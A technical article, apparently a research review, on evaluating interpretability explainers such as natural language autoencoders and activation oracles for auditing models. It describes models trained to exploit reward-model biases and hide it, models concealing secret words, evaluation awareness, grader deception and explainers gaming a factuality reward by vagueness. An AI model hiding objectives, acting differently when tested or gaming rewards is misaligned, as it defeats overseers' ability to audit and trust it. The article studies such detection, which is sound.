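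A simple model shows why averages do better. Suppose the score for each output is the checkpoint's true quality *q*, plus a bias *b* for or against that checkpoint's way of writing, plus random error with standard deviation σ. If checkpoints A and B each produce *n* outputs, the difference between their average scores is

$$(q_A - q_B) + (b_A - b_B) + \text{error},\qquad \text{with standard deviation } \sigma\sqrt{2/n}$$

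Suppose A is better by 2 points on a 100-point scale and σ is 20. A scores higher only 53 per cent of the time with one output each, but 99 per cent of the time with 1,000 each. More outputs reduce random error but not bias, so if the grader also gives B 3 extra points for its style, A scores higher in only 13 per cent of comparisons with 1,000 outputs each, and almost never with 10,000.

Checkpoint selection requires a ranking of systems, where each checkpoint is one system. An auditor deciding which of two explanations to believe needs a ranking of single outputs, as does any training method that rewards individual answers.

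### Outliers and small gaps

A high correlation across systems can still be misleading, as Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, showed with results from the 2019 Conference on Machine Translation. People had scored the translations from 0 to 100. A few systems were much worse than the others, and the researchers recalculated the correlations without them:

| Metric and languages | All systems | Without outliers |
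|---|---|---|
| BLEU, English to German | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| YiSi-2, English to German | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| BLEU, English to Kazakh | 0.85 | 0.58 |

YiSi-2 scores a translation by comparing it with the original sentence, without a reference translation. Its correlation of 0.92 with human judgments came entirely from giving low scores to two bad systems. Among the other 20 systems, it was no better than chance.

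The early checkpoints of a training run can have the same effect. Suppose the quality of nine late checkpoints is unrelated to their scores, and both vary with a standard deviation of 1 point. If one early checkpoint that is 10 points lower on both is added, the correlation across all ten is about 0.91, but the score is still useless for choosing among the nine late ones, which are the only realistic candidates. A team testing a metric should leave out the start of the run.

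Automatic metrics are also unreliable when the gap between two systems is small. Mathur and colleagues compared the metrics with human judgements on 1,362 pairs of systems. People judged a gain of one or two BLEU points, the size most papers reported, to be a real improvement only about half the time. Even with a gap of three to five points, about a quarter of the pairs were of similar quality. Newer metrics that compare meanings through a language model's internal representations made fewer errors. However, more than half of the wrong decisions made by any one of the five metrics were made by all of them, so agreement between metrics is only weak evidence that a decision is right.

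### What human ratings miss

Researchers usually treat human ratings as the gold standard, but someone who reads one output at a time can't tell which outputs a model never produces. If five answers to a question are equally good, a model that varies among all five will get the same ratings as one that always gives the same answer.

Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, dealt with this by combining ratings with likelihood. They ask how well an ideal classifier could tell a model's text from reference text. If the two kinds are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a text *y* is a reference:

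$$\Pr(\text{reference}\mid y) = \frac{P(y)}{P(y)+Q(y)}$$

As before, *P* is the distribution of references and *Q* is the model's. The classifier needs only the probability of a text *y* under each. The model supplies *Q*(*y*), but *P*(*y*) is unknown, so the researchers substituted the average of 20 crowdworkers' ratings of how typical the text is. On Reddit comments, such ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with how often the comment occurred.

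Their score, HUSE (Human Unified with Statistical Evaluation), is twice the error rate of a simple classifier that uses the ratings and the model's log-probability per word. A score of 1 means that the classifier can't tell the two kinds of text apart, and 0 means that it always can. Running the classifier on the ratings alone gives a quality score, HUSE-Q. Any further improvement from adding the model's probabilities must come from missing diversity, which gives

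$$\text{HUSE-D} = 1 + \text{HUSE} - \text{HUSE-Q}$$

Lowering the temperature had opposite effects on the two parts:

| Task and temperature | Quality | Diversity | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines, 1.0 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| News headlines, 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Chat replies, 1.0 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Chat replies, 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Lowering the temperature greatly improved the headline model's ratings. But the model then gave almost no probability to good headlines such as "NFL's Bills shake up front office", so the classifier could more easily distinguish its distribution from the real one.

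The best argument for keeping likelihood as one of several measures for an explainer is that it can detect generic answers that human raters might accept. Suppose an oracle answers every question about a chatbot's behaviour with "It is trying to be helpful". Each answer is true, and a rater who sees them one at a time might accept them all. But the oracle's held-out loss would be high, because it gives very little probability to references that mention a pirate accent or a secret instruction.

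However, HUSE also penalises a checkpoint for always choosing the same correct wording when several exist, which doesn't harm an auditor. A HUSE score can show that a model is poor but not that it is good, because a better classifier might find differences that this one missed. Hashimoto and colleagues also warn against measuring perplexity on a model's full distribution and quality on its beam-search output, because the model then looks both varied and good although its output is never both at once. The same warning applies to an explainer that has a good loss at temperature 1 and gets good marks for its greedy answers.

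### How well LLM judges agree with people

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so most evaluations of generated text now use an LLM judge. How well the judge agrees with people depends heavily on what it has to decide. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) reports that, on labels for story features such as completeness, genre and tone, the judge matched the combined human label 89.9 per cent of the time, while people matched each other 91.6 per cent of the time. For marketing ideas, *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) reports rank correlations with human panels that were typically 0.35 or lower, and changing the judge often reordered the models.

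Percentages like 89.9 include agreement by luck. Cohen's κ (kappa) corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement expected by chance. If a judge and a person each call 90 per cent of explanations good, they will agree on 82 per cent even if they choose at random. An observed agreement of 90 per cent would then be a κ of only 0.44.

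Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges with about 541,000 judgements. On MT-Bench, which records people's preferences between chatbot answers, a judge with 85 per cent agreement had a κ, which corrects for chance agreement, of about 0.48. Chance may not explain the whole gap, because the raw figure leaves out cases that people called a tie. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, κ ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, so a judge that agrees with people's preferences may still be bad at identifying correct answers. Very consistent judges can also be unreliable. Two judges almost always gave the same verdict when shown the same pair again, but the order of the answers influenced their choice.

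Checkpoint selection needs reliable rankings more than reliable single verdicts, and many researchers had hoped that judges' errors would average out. Han and Kim (2026) tested whether they do in a preregistered study, *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*. Five judges compared answers in 4,000 contests from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for one of two anonymous answers. The researchers then ranked the nine chatbots by each judge's verdicts and by the users' votes. The last column gives the number of chatbot pairs, out of 36, that were in the wrong order, calculated from the reported rank correlations.

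| Judge | κ with single votes | Rank correlation | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 |

Two judges with poor agreement on single contests still produced nearly the right ranking. The other three did not, and more verdicts would not have corrected their rankings. On 23 pairs of chatbots with a clear difference in votes, Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably matched the voters' preference on 22 after only 25 verdicts per pair. Opus failed to do so on 8 pairs and Luna on 16 at every sample size tested, up to 100 verdicts. The simple model above predicts this persistent failure when a judge is biased.

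Adding a second judge helped only by filtering out Luna's mistakes, and pairing Luna with another judge gave a conclusion for only 35 per cent of the comparisons. Haiku and Flash-Lite both made the same single mistake.

These results measure agreement with voters, who may prefer an attractive answer to a correct one. Han and Kim suggest that the larger Claude models may apply stricter standards than casual users do. The κ values also look worse than they should because the sample excluded tie votes, so every tie from a judge counted as a disagreement. Luna ran with reasoning switched off, which may explain its poor result.

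### Length, style and self-preference

Judges' best-known bias is towards longer answers, and recent studies disagree about whether judges still have it. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict for any of their 21 judges. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five of the same models and got different results. Each pair in this test contained an answer and an expanded version about 2.8 times as long, and an unbiased judge should declare a tie. The table shows how much more often each judge chose the longer version than the shorter one, and how much more often it chose text with markdown formatting (headings, bullet points and bold type) than plain prose with the same content. A score of 1 would mean that the judge always chose the longer or formatted version.

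| Judge | Longer answer | Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

The difference in method probably matters, because Soumik's pairs isolate length, whereas ordinary answers of different lengths also differ in quality. The preference for markdown is larger and doesn't seem to arise because formatted answers are easier to read. On 30 of the pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57 per cent of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73 to 97 per cent of the time. An explainer that starts to format its answers partway through training could therefore rise in a judge's ranking without becoming more accurate. Part of the error is avoidable, since Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people rose by 11.5 percentage points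 when Soumik showed it each pair in both orders and asked for step-by-step reasoning with marks on five criteria.

LLM judges may also favour their own writing. Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, reported in September 2026 that they prefer their own responses 70 per cent more often than people do. In Han and Kim's data, three of the five judges favoured their own provider's chatbots more than the voters did, but Haiku favoured its provider's less. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that detailed marking criteria don't remove the problem.

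A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticises early measurements for not separating this explanation from bias. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separates the two by using tasks with objectively correct answers, and finds that much of the preference is deserved. Harmful self-preference appears mainly on questions that the judge gets wrong, and long reasoning before the verdict reduces it.

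That exception is a problem for explainers, because a judge given only text can't independently determine what an activation contains. Claude models wrote the warm-start descriptions for several NLAs and also graded some of the resulting explanations, so a checkpoint that kept more of Claude's style might have had an advantage.

### Grading a description of something the grader can't see

Readers can check an ordinary summary against the article. They can also tell whether an explanation of an activation is fluent, specific and relevant to the question, and if they have the source text, they can check claims about it. But neither a person nor an LLM judge can look at the activation to see, for example, whether the target model had concluded that it was being tested.

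This can distort a comparison even if the judge is usually right. Suppose a judge accepts 90 per cent of true answers and 60 per cent of false ones because they sound plausible. Checkpoint A gives true answers half the time and B 60 per cent of the time. The judge accepts

$$0.5\times 0.9 + 0.5\times 0.6 = 75\%$$

of A's answers and 78 per cent of B's. A ten-point gap has shrunk to three, and detecting it takes about eight times as many graded answers. If A's false answers are more fluent and the judge accepts 75 per cent of them, A's total rises to 82.5 per cent and the worse checkpoint wins.

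In June 2026, Bauer and colleagues tried to improve activation oracles after their main training. They found it hard to get an LLM judge to label answers correctly as good or bad, even with explicit criteria. They also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The results were unstable, and training often ended in mode collapse, where a model's output narrows to a few kinds of answer.

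They don't explain the collapse, but unreliable labels could contribute to it. If a judge tends to give higher scores to answers with a confident tone or a certain layout, an oracle can score well by giving every activation the same sort of answer. Ratings of single answers would not reveal this, for the reason Hashimoto and colleagues gave.

In another experiment, the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward answers that were specific enough to be proved wrong, added some insight, followed the instructions and were not obviously false. The reward also included a swap test, which checks whether the answer changes when the oracle receives activations from a different context. Scores rose on some tests and fell on others, and the researchers weren't confident that the new oracle was more useful. They still consider reinforcement learning promising, but say the main bottleneck is the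 judge's inability to separate good answers from bad.

Bazzani and Mossing's brief factuality reward for NLAs worked better, probably because their judge only had to check claims against the source text.

Some of AObench's tests use LLM judges, which Bauer and colleagues describe as noisy on open-ended answers, but their training recipes ranked in the same order across random seeds and small changes to the recipe. A judge can apparently detect a large average difference between oracles even when it is too unreliable to label the individual answers that DPO learns from. Neighbouring checkpoints usually differ by less than those recipes did, so a judge that can rank the recipes may not be able to rank the checkpoints.

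Bauer and colleagues recommend reading the outputs of every new checkpoint as well as running the benchmark. Reading them should expose any mode collapse, but not a false claim about the target's reasoning that sounds plausible.

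## Testing whether an explanation is true and comes from the activations

A fluent explanation can be false, be true without coming from the activation, or come from the activation but only repeat the transcript. Each fault needs its own test. Suppose a user writes "I've just come off a night shift on the ward", and an explainer describes the target's activation with "The user is a nurse".

| Question | Test |
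|---|---|
| Is the claim true? | Use conversations where the researchers know the user's job |
| Does it depend on the activation? | Swap in an activation from a taxi driver's conversation and see whether the answer changes |
| Does it add to the transcript? | Ask a strong language model that sees only the transcript |

An explainer could pass the swap test by recovering the word "ward" from the activation and guessing the user's job from that word. The claim would be true and would depend on the activation, but the target may never have represented the user's job.

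### Facts planted in the target

Nobody has a full list of what an ordinary activation encodes, so researchers often fine-tune a model to learn a fact that the test prompts never mention, then check whether an explainer can name that fact.

For the secret-word game, also called Taboo, Karvonen and colleagues used 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B, each trained to hint at a different word without stating it. They ran every copy on prompts meant to extract the word, gave the oracle the activations from the whole prompt and asked it directly for the word. They wrote two versions of the question and kept the one that did better on validation prompts.

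With that one question, the oracle succeeded 21 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. The earlier methods used hand-tuned pipelines of up to four steps. The oracle's lead was smaller, 59 per cent to 52, when the secret was an encoded instruction in the prompt. Methods that don't look inside the model also do well. One of the best has the target continue a user's message that begins "The secret is". The oracle matched or beat the best of these methods on two of three kinds of secret.

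Scores from different versions of the game aren't comparable. In Bazzani and Mossing's version for NLAs, a judge reads the explanation and makes three guesses at the word, which is easier than giving one answer.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) introduced PersonaQA, a test with more varied facts. The target is trained on biographies of invented people, including each person's country, favourite food and favourite sport. It is then given a prompt that contains a person's name but none of these facts, and the explainer must supply the missing facts.

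Karvonen and colleagues built their own version with 100 people and 500 biographies and interviews for each. Their oracles for open models answered about 14 per cent of questions correctly, compared with about 5 per cent for untrained copies of the targets. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 per cent.

The 14 per cent score is hard to judge because nobody knows the highest possible score. The fine-tuned targets answered more than 80 per cent of open questions about these people, but did little better than chance on yes/no questions about the same facts, so their activations may not encode the facts reliably. On a related dataset, a linear classifier trained directly on activations reached only about 25 per cent.

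### Why accuracy needs a specificity score beside it

An NLA explanation contains many claims, and a planted fact tests only one of them. To check the rest, Bazzani and Mossing generated one explanation at a random position in each of 1,000 documents. Claude Opus 4.8 divided each explanation into claims about the text, predictions of what comes next and uncheckable claims. It then compared the claims about the text with the document. Claim accuracy is the number of claims marked correct divided by the number marked either correct or incorrect.

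In a similar analysis, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that appeared in the explanations of several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Both patterns help an auditor decide which claims about the text to trust, but they may not hold for claims about the target's reasoning.

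If explanations are scored only on accuracy, an explainer can score higher by leaving things out. Suppose one explanation makes six correct claims and three incorrect ones, while another correctly describes the text as academic and in English but adds nothing else. The first is 67 per cent accurate and the second 100 per cent, but an auditor would learn more from the first.

This happened when Bazzani and Mossing rewarded factual claims throughout NLA training. One test document announces a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola University in Chicago. The NLA trained with the factuality reward described it as an "Academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation", which is correct but would fit thousands of other documents.

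A simple calculation shows why a factuality reward can have this effect. If a correct claim earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses *k* points, a claim that is correct with probability *p* raises the expected reward only if

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

With a penalty of 3 points, the explainer should leave out any detail that is less than 75 per cent likely to be right. Many of an NLA's specific claims would fall below that threshold.

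Even when Bazzani and Mossing used the reward for only the last 50 rounds, the explanations' vagueness score, assigned by Claude Opus 4.8, rose from 3.2 to 3.6, so some of the gain in accuracy may still have come from being vaguer. The judge's instructions for this phase were to give almost no credit to vague statements, and to neither reward nor penalize claims about the model's inner state, since the judge couldn't check them. The reward therefore did nothing directly to improve claims about the model's inner state, which are the ones auditors most need.

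Bauer and colleagues score hallucination and specificity separately on AObench. The hallucination score combines four tests: whether an answer is obviously wrong, names the right subject area, detects missing information and predicts a hidden number. The specificity test checks whether a description of the target's reasoning is concrete enough to be proved wrong.

Bauer and colleagues designed AObench partly because activation oracles had proved hard to use on safety-relevant tasks in tests from March 2026. In those tests, a judge rated 49 per cent of 77 answers about the target's reasoning as vague or generic. For example, when the target was working through a logic puzzle about liars, the oracle's answer described the puzzle in general terms but included little about the step the target was on.

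### Text inversion

An explainer can give a specific, correct answer without extracting any information about the target's reasoning. Suppose the target processes the text "United States", and someone asks the explainer what currency the country uses. The target may have retrieved "dollar" while processing the text, and the explainer may have decoded that from the activation. But the explainer could also have decoded only the words "United States" and supplied the currency from its own training. Accuracy scores and held-out loss can't detect this second case, called text inversion, because the answer is the same in both.

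Li and colleagues tested whether existing benchmarks could rule it out. They used six sets of questions like the one about currency and compared three methods. The first is an explainer that they trained themselves, using Pan and colleagues' method and the LatentQA dataset. The second, Patchscopes, inserts an activation into an untrained copy of the model. The third gives an ordinary model the text and the question, with no activations at all. Average accuracy over the six sets was:

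| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| LatentQA explainer | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| Text only | 64% | 68% |

They also carried out text inversion deliberately, training one model to rebuild the input text from layer-15 activations and giving the rebuilt text to a second model that received no activations. The second model answered correctly 64 per cent of the time on average, compared with 61 per cent for the explainer reading the same layer. An explainer could therefore do well on this benchmark by text inversion alone, although the result doesn't prove that this one did.

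PersonaQA is a better test, because the answers aren't in the text. Li and colleagues made three versions. In one, each person's attributes fit the associations of their name, so a Portuguese name might go with Portugal. In another, they shuffled the attributes among the people. In the last, they invented both the names and the attributes. The target learned the facts in every version, but the explainer did not. These are averages over six attributes for Llama:

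| Version | Text only | LatentQA explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the names | 15% | 33% |
| Shuffled attributes | 1% | 4% |
| Invented names and attributes | 0% | 0% |

The explainer did well only when it could predict the answer from the name. Li and colleagues also reversed the situation, using an explainer that had learned the invented facts and a target that had not. A faithful explainer should have scored close to zero, but this one's answers matched the invented facts 27 per cent of the time on average. Some may have matched by chance, because the explainer had probably learned no more than ten possible values for each attribute.

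The same problem occurs outside the laboratory when an oracle and its target contain the same information. The March 2026 tests included topics that Qwen3-32B has information about but avoids discussing, such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The oracle for this model revealed some of the censored facts, but it did so more readily without activations. It had started as a copy of the target, so it contained the same facts, and its training had apparently weakened the censorship.

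Karvonen and colleagues' oracles did better on PersonaQA than Li and colleagues' explainer. Karvonen's version of the dataset also had shuffled attributes, and the oracles had never trained on the biographies, so stereotypes or prior knowledge can't easily explain a score of 14 or 35 per cent. The oracles' much broader training data probably helped, but the two versions of the dataset differ too much for a direct comparison.

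### Identical text, different activations

A more direct test for text inversion keeps the text the same and changes the activation. One AObench test takes activations from identical tokens in different contexts, gives them to the oracle, and checks whether its answers differ in meaning. An oracle that only recovers those tokens would answer the same way each time.

The original oracles did badly on an early test of this kind in March 2026. The researchers gave Qwen3-32B pairs of problems, one complete and one with a necessary fact missing. They found 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that occurred in the model's reasoning on both versions. The oracle gave the same verdict on both versions in 53 of the 54 cases, and never correctly identified what was missing. It reported missing information in 59 per cent of the complete problems.

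Bauer and colleagues report a significant improvement on the AObench test with their new recipe. But different answers don't entirely rule out text inversion, because an activation also carries traces of earlier text. In another of the March 2026 experiments, researchers edited the target's earlier reasoning but left the tokens under study unchanged. Whenever the oracle updated its answer correctly, it repeated a keyword from just before those tokens.

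Comparing explanations of different models' activations on the same text closes this gap. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three copies of each of four open models, one to conceal the word "moon", one "ship" and one "snow". They gave all three copies the same prompts, which contained none of these words, and explained the activations with the original model's NLA, which had not been trained on the copies. At positions with identical text, the explanations named the copy's own secret word 12 to 25 per cent of the time and another copy's word at most 2.8 per cent.

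The size of this effect can be written as

$$D = \Pr(\text{claim} \mid \text{own activation}) - \Pr(\text{claim} \mid \text{swapped activation})$$

If *D* is close to zero, the claim comes from the question, the shared text or the explainer's own tendencies. For the secret words, *D* was at least 9 percentage points. The text was the same and the NLA had no information about the fine-tuning, so the difference must have come from the activations.

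The test establishes this only for the secret words. Other claims in the same explanations could still come from text inversion or from the verbalizer's own assumptions. Denamganaï found that descriptions of the same activations by an NLA and an activation oracle shared only a minority of concepts. Some of that difference is harmless, because an activation encodes more than one short text can cover, but an auditor would get different accounts from the two tools.

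### Claims about what the target believes

A claim such as "the model thinks this is a test" has no reference answer to compare it with. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead changed how much a conversation looked like a test and checked whether the explanations changed too.

Researchers took 50 random tokens from each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses and counted the transcript as showing awareness of being tested if at least one explanation referred to a test. This flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts on ten of 16 actual evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its output.

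The researchers then took a vector that represents being tested and added it to the target's activations or subtracted it from them. On all six evaluations they tried, the explanations showed more awareness of being tested when they added the vector and less when they subtracted it. Rewriting prompts to look more like real requests lowered this awareness or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations, although some of the differences could be due to chance.

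These results show that the explanations depend on something real in the target. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* accepts that some internal state distinguishes tests from real use, but argues that this doesn't show that the English description of that state is correct. For instance, the state could represent "this looks like an exam question" without any belief about being watched. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn that the measure isn't calibrated, so a rate of 20 per cent doesn't mean that the model believes it is in a test 20 per cent of the time.

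Another test is to edit the explanation and see whether the target's behaviour changes to match. When Opus 4.6 was partway through a rhyme, an NLA explanation suggested that it planned to end with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the explanation to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the target's activation. The intervention worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. This is good evidence that the activation influences the rhyme, but the low success rate suggests that the explanation captures only part of the plan.

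### Predicting the effect of a prompt edit

Even an explanation that describes the activation correctly may add nothing useful to the transcript. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of this. Its system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), finds surprising behaviour in ordinary conversations and runs experiments to identify the causes.

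In one case, a user showed Gemma-3-27B a short program with a function that takes two numbers called "max" and "min". Gemma misstated the range of the function's output in 26 of 30 responses. When an AI investigator renamed the numbers "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the misleading names had caused it.

CHIVE turns these experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if it changed the rate by 15 points or less. The false claims are plausible because the investigator thought each edit was worth testing. Filtering out unclear and unrepeatable cases left 1,294 claims about Gemma.

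A separate AI agent then estimated the probability that each claim was true. It always saw the transcript, and in some conditions it could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder. The agents could not edit the prompt or change the activations, since that would amount to running the experiment. The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is chance:

| Agent | Transcript only | With AO | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
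|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the agents, and two of the tools made Gemini considerably worse. The result was the same for a second target, Qwen3-8B. Allowing more calls or explaining more positions made no difference for Opus, and neither did an automated overnight search by Claude Fable 5 for better prompts and settings.

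The agents did use the tools. The NLA changed Opus's verdict on 16 per cent of the true claims and 10 per cent of the false ones, usually towards "this edit won't matter". Accuracy rose from 74 to 81 per cent on false claims but fell from 73 to 63 per cent on true ones.

In one case where the NLA misled the agent, Gemma had to choose a channel on the streaming site Twitch and picked "xqc", which appeared in the prompt only as a default setting for another tool. The explanations mentioned famous streamers, of whom xqc is one. The agent took this to mean that Gemma had chosen a celebrity, and wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect. Without the NLA, the agent had leaned towards the correct answer.

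The explanations usually mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but hardly ever linked them. In a subset of 479 true claims, a judge found that the NLA output explicitly stated the cause for only three. Weaker hints appeared for 47 per cent of true claims and 30 per cent of false ones, but adding them to the agent's prediction from the transcript raised the AUC by only 0.001, so they mostly repeated information already in the transcript.

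### Other comparisons with the transcript

The March 2026 tests had already shown that much of what activation oracles got right was available from text. In one experiment, researchers asked an oracle why Qwen3-32B was about to abandon a line of reasoning, and about 10 per cent of the oracle's answers were both correct and specific. After the researchers removed questions a language model could answer from the preceding text alone, about 5 per cent remained.

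When given the whole response, the oracle detected sycophancy with an AUC of 0.60, compared with 0.77 for a simple classifier on the same activations. The classifier's score is probably too high, because the researchers tested it on its own training data. The oracle did better at detecting an artificial change. When researchers added a weak "pirate" vector to the target's activations, the oracle detected it before a model reading only the output could detect any difference.

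Bauer and colleagues argue that some of the early tests were unfair to oracles. Sycophancy scores depended heavily on how the answers were read, as their AUC of 0.83 showed, and giving an oracle only one activation can hide what it can do. On a similar test of why Qwen3-8B was about to change course, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation. With the last 50, it scored 2.10, better than Qwen3-8B did when reading the full text.

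They also tried a stronger control, a model trained on the same task as the oracle but given the text instead of the activations. It performed about as well as the oracle. They ran this comparison only once, early in the project, and don't regard it as strong evidence. If the result held up, an oracle could still show which information a particular activation contains, but it would have no advantage for monitoring.

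### An audit in which the NLA helped

The best evidence that an explainer can add something comes from Anthropic's auditing game. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the target to exploit 47 of them and hide this.

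The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could talk to the target and, depending on the condition, use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data. To succeed, it had to discover that the target had learned that its odd habits exploited documented flaws in reward models. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports with a rubric that two researchers had adjusted until Opus's verdicts matched their own on 22 reports.

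Without training data, an NLA raised the auditors' win rate from under 3 per cent to between 12 and 15 per cent. In a typical win, the auditor got the target to add chocolate to a recipe, then read explanations that described this as a known reward-model bias. The NLA helped auditors see what the target's odd habits had in common, but did not help them find more of those habits.

NLAs also raised the success rate when auditors could search all the training data. But when auditors could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, they often found these documents almost immediately, and the NLA gave no benefit.

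Two features of the design probably made the task easier. The researchers used a layer where earlier work had found signs of reward-model bias, and an NLA for a later layer did not mention reward models. The NLA also started as a copy of the fine-tuned target, so its weights contained knowledge of the fictional study. It might have mentioned the study because of that knowledge rather than the activations, as Li and colleagues' explainer did with invented people. Running the same NLA on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would show how often it does this.

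A fact recovered from the NLA's memory is still useful to an auditor who only wants to find the hidden objective, because the NLA inherited that memory from the target. But such a fact would not show that the target was thinking about the study while writing the recipe. Anthropic describes the game as a toy model of misalignment and interprets the result cautiously.

### How these results fit together

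An activation *h* depends only on the text *x* that the target has processed and on the target's weights *W*:

$$h = f_W(x)$$

An auditor with the transcript already has *x*, so they can learn something new from the activation only if it reflects a property of the weights that they couldn't have guessed. Fine-tuning had given the targets in the auditing game and the secret-word tests such a property. No outside reader could know about the fictional study or guess from an ordinary prompt that the secret word was "moon".

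CHIVE's targets were ordinary chat models, and its agents were strong language models that could already predict much of the targets' behaviour from the transcript. The cause of each behaviour was also in the prompt, which the agents could see. They needed to know whether a given part of the prompt had caused the behaviour, and the tools' output rarely included this.

The tests also require different kinds of success. An auditor looking for a secret can read many explanations and needs only one good lead. If explanations name the secret word at 12 per cent of positions, and the positions were independent, 20 explanations would include the word at least once 92 per cent of the time. Positions aren't independent, so the actual figure could be lower, but the word would still stand out because it isn't in the prompt. In CHIVE, the agent had to judge every claim, and nothing in the explanations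 stood out in this way.

The value of an explanation also depends on who reads it. NLA explanations helped Qwen3-8B date book excerpts, but Bazzani and Mossing found that Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the excerpts alone. An auditor with access to Opus could date the book without the NLA, but would still need it to find out whether Qwen had represented the date.

Karvonen and colleagues raise a similar doubt about using NLAs to generate hypotheses. They described four odd behaviours from the original NLA paper to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, both trained before the paper appeared, without revealing the causes. In every case, the model's first three guesses included the cause the NLA had suggested in at least six of ten attempts. For the replies in the wrong language, Opus 4.1 guessed faulty training data first in nine of ten attempts.

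An auditor with a list of plausible causes still has to work out which is right, and CHIVE suggests that current tools are weak at this. Karvonen and colleagues note that CHIVE tested fairly simple behaviours, while published audits often deal with more elaborate ones, such as writing code to deceive a grader, which activations may represent more clearly. They still recommend treating causal claims from these tools as only suggestive, and stating in each audit which findings a reader could have taken from the transcript.

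## Choosing a checkpoint and validating it for oversight

Held-out loss works best as a filter at the start of the selection. After that, a team has to compare the text that the remaining checkpoints generate. The procedure has five steps:

1. Use held-out loss, split by task, to discard failed runs and look for overfitting.
2. Take a spread of the remaining checkpoints and generate text from each under the settings auditors will use.
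3. Score the text on several auditing evaluations.
4. Choose a checkpoint by a rule fixed in advance.
5. Test that checkpoint once, on tasks that played no part in the choice.

### Narrowing the field

If a run's loss is far above that of similar runs, the run has probably failed, and there is no need to read its output. A loss that rises late in a run is a weaker reason to discard a checkpoint, because overconfidence can raise the loss even as the answers improve. If the loss on a task still rises after a temperature adjustment, the checkpoint may be overfitting on that task, but one or two such checkpoints should remain candidates in case their text is better.

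The candidates should also include the last checkpoint, which was hard to beat with selection rules in the tests by Chang and colleagues. The others should be more closely spaced early in training, when scores change fastest. For an NLA run like those of Bazzani and Mossing, a reasonable set is iterations 50, 100, 150, 200, 300, 400 and 500.

Auditors choose where to read activations as well as how to decode. Karvonen and colleagues got their best results on the secret-word game from the single token that opens the assistant's turn, but needed the whole prompt for their other two kinds of secret. When Bazzani and Mossing averaged activations over wider windows, the secret word became harder to recover, but invented facts became easier to spot until the window was longer than the invented passage. A team that compares checkpoints at one token and then audits with wide windows may have chosen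 the wrong checkpoint.

### The best of ten equal checkpoints

Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 60 per cent, and each answers its own 100 test items. The standard error of each score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times 0.4}{100}} \approx 0.049$$

or 4.9 percentage points. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The best checkpoint will therefore score about 67.5 per cent on average, although it is no better than the rest.

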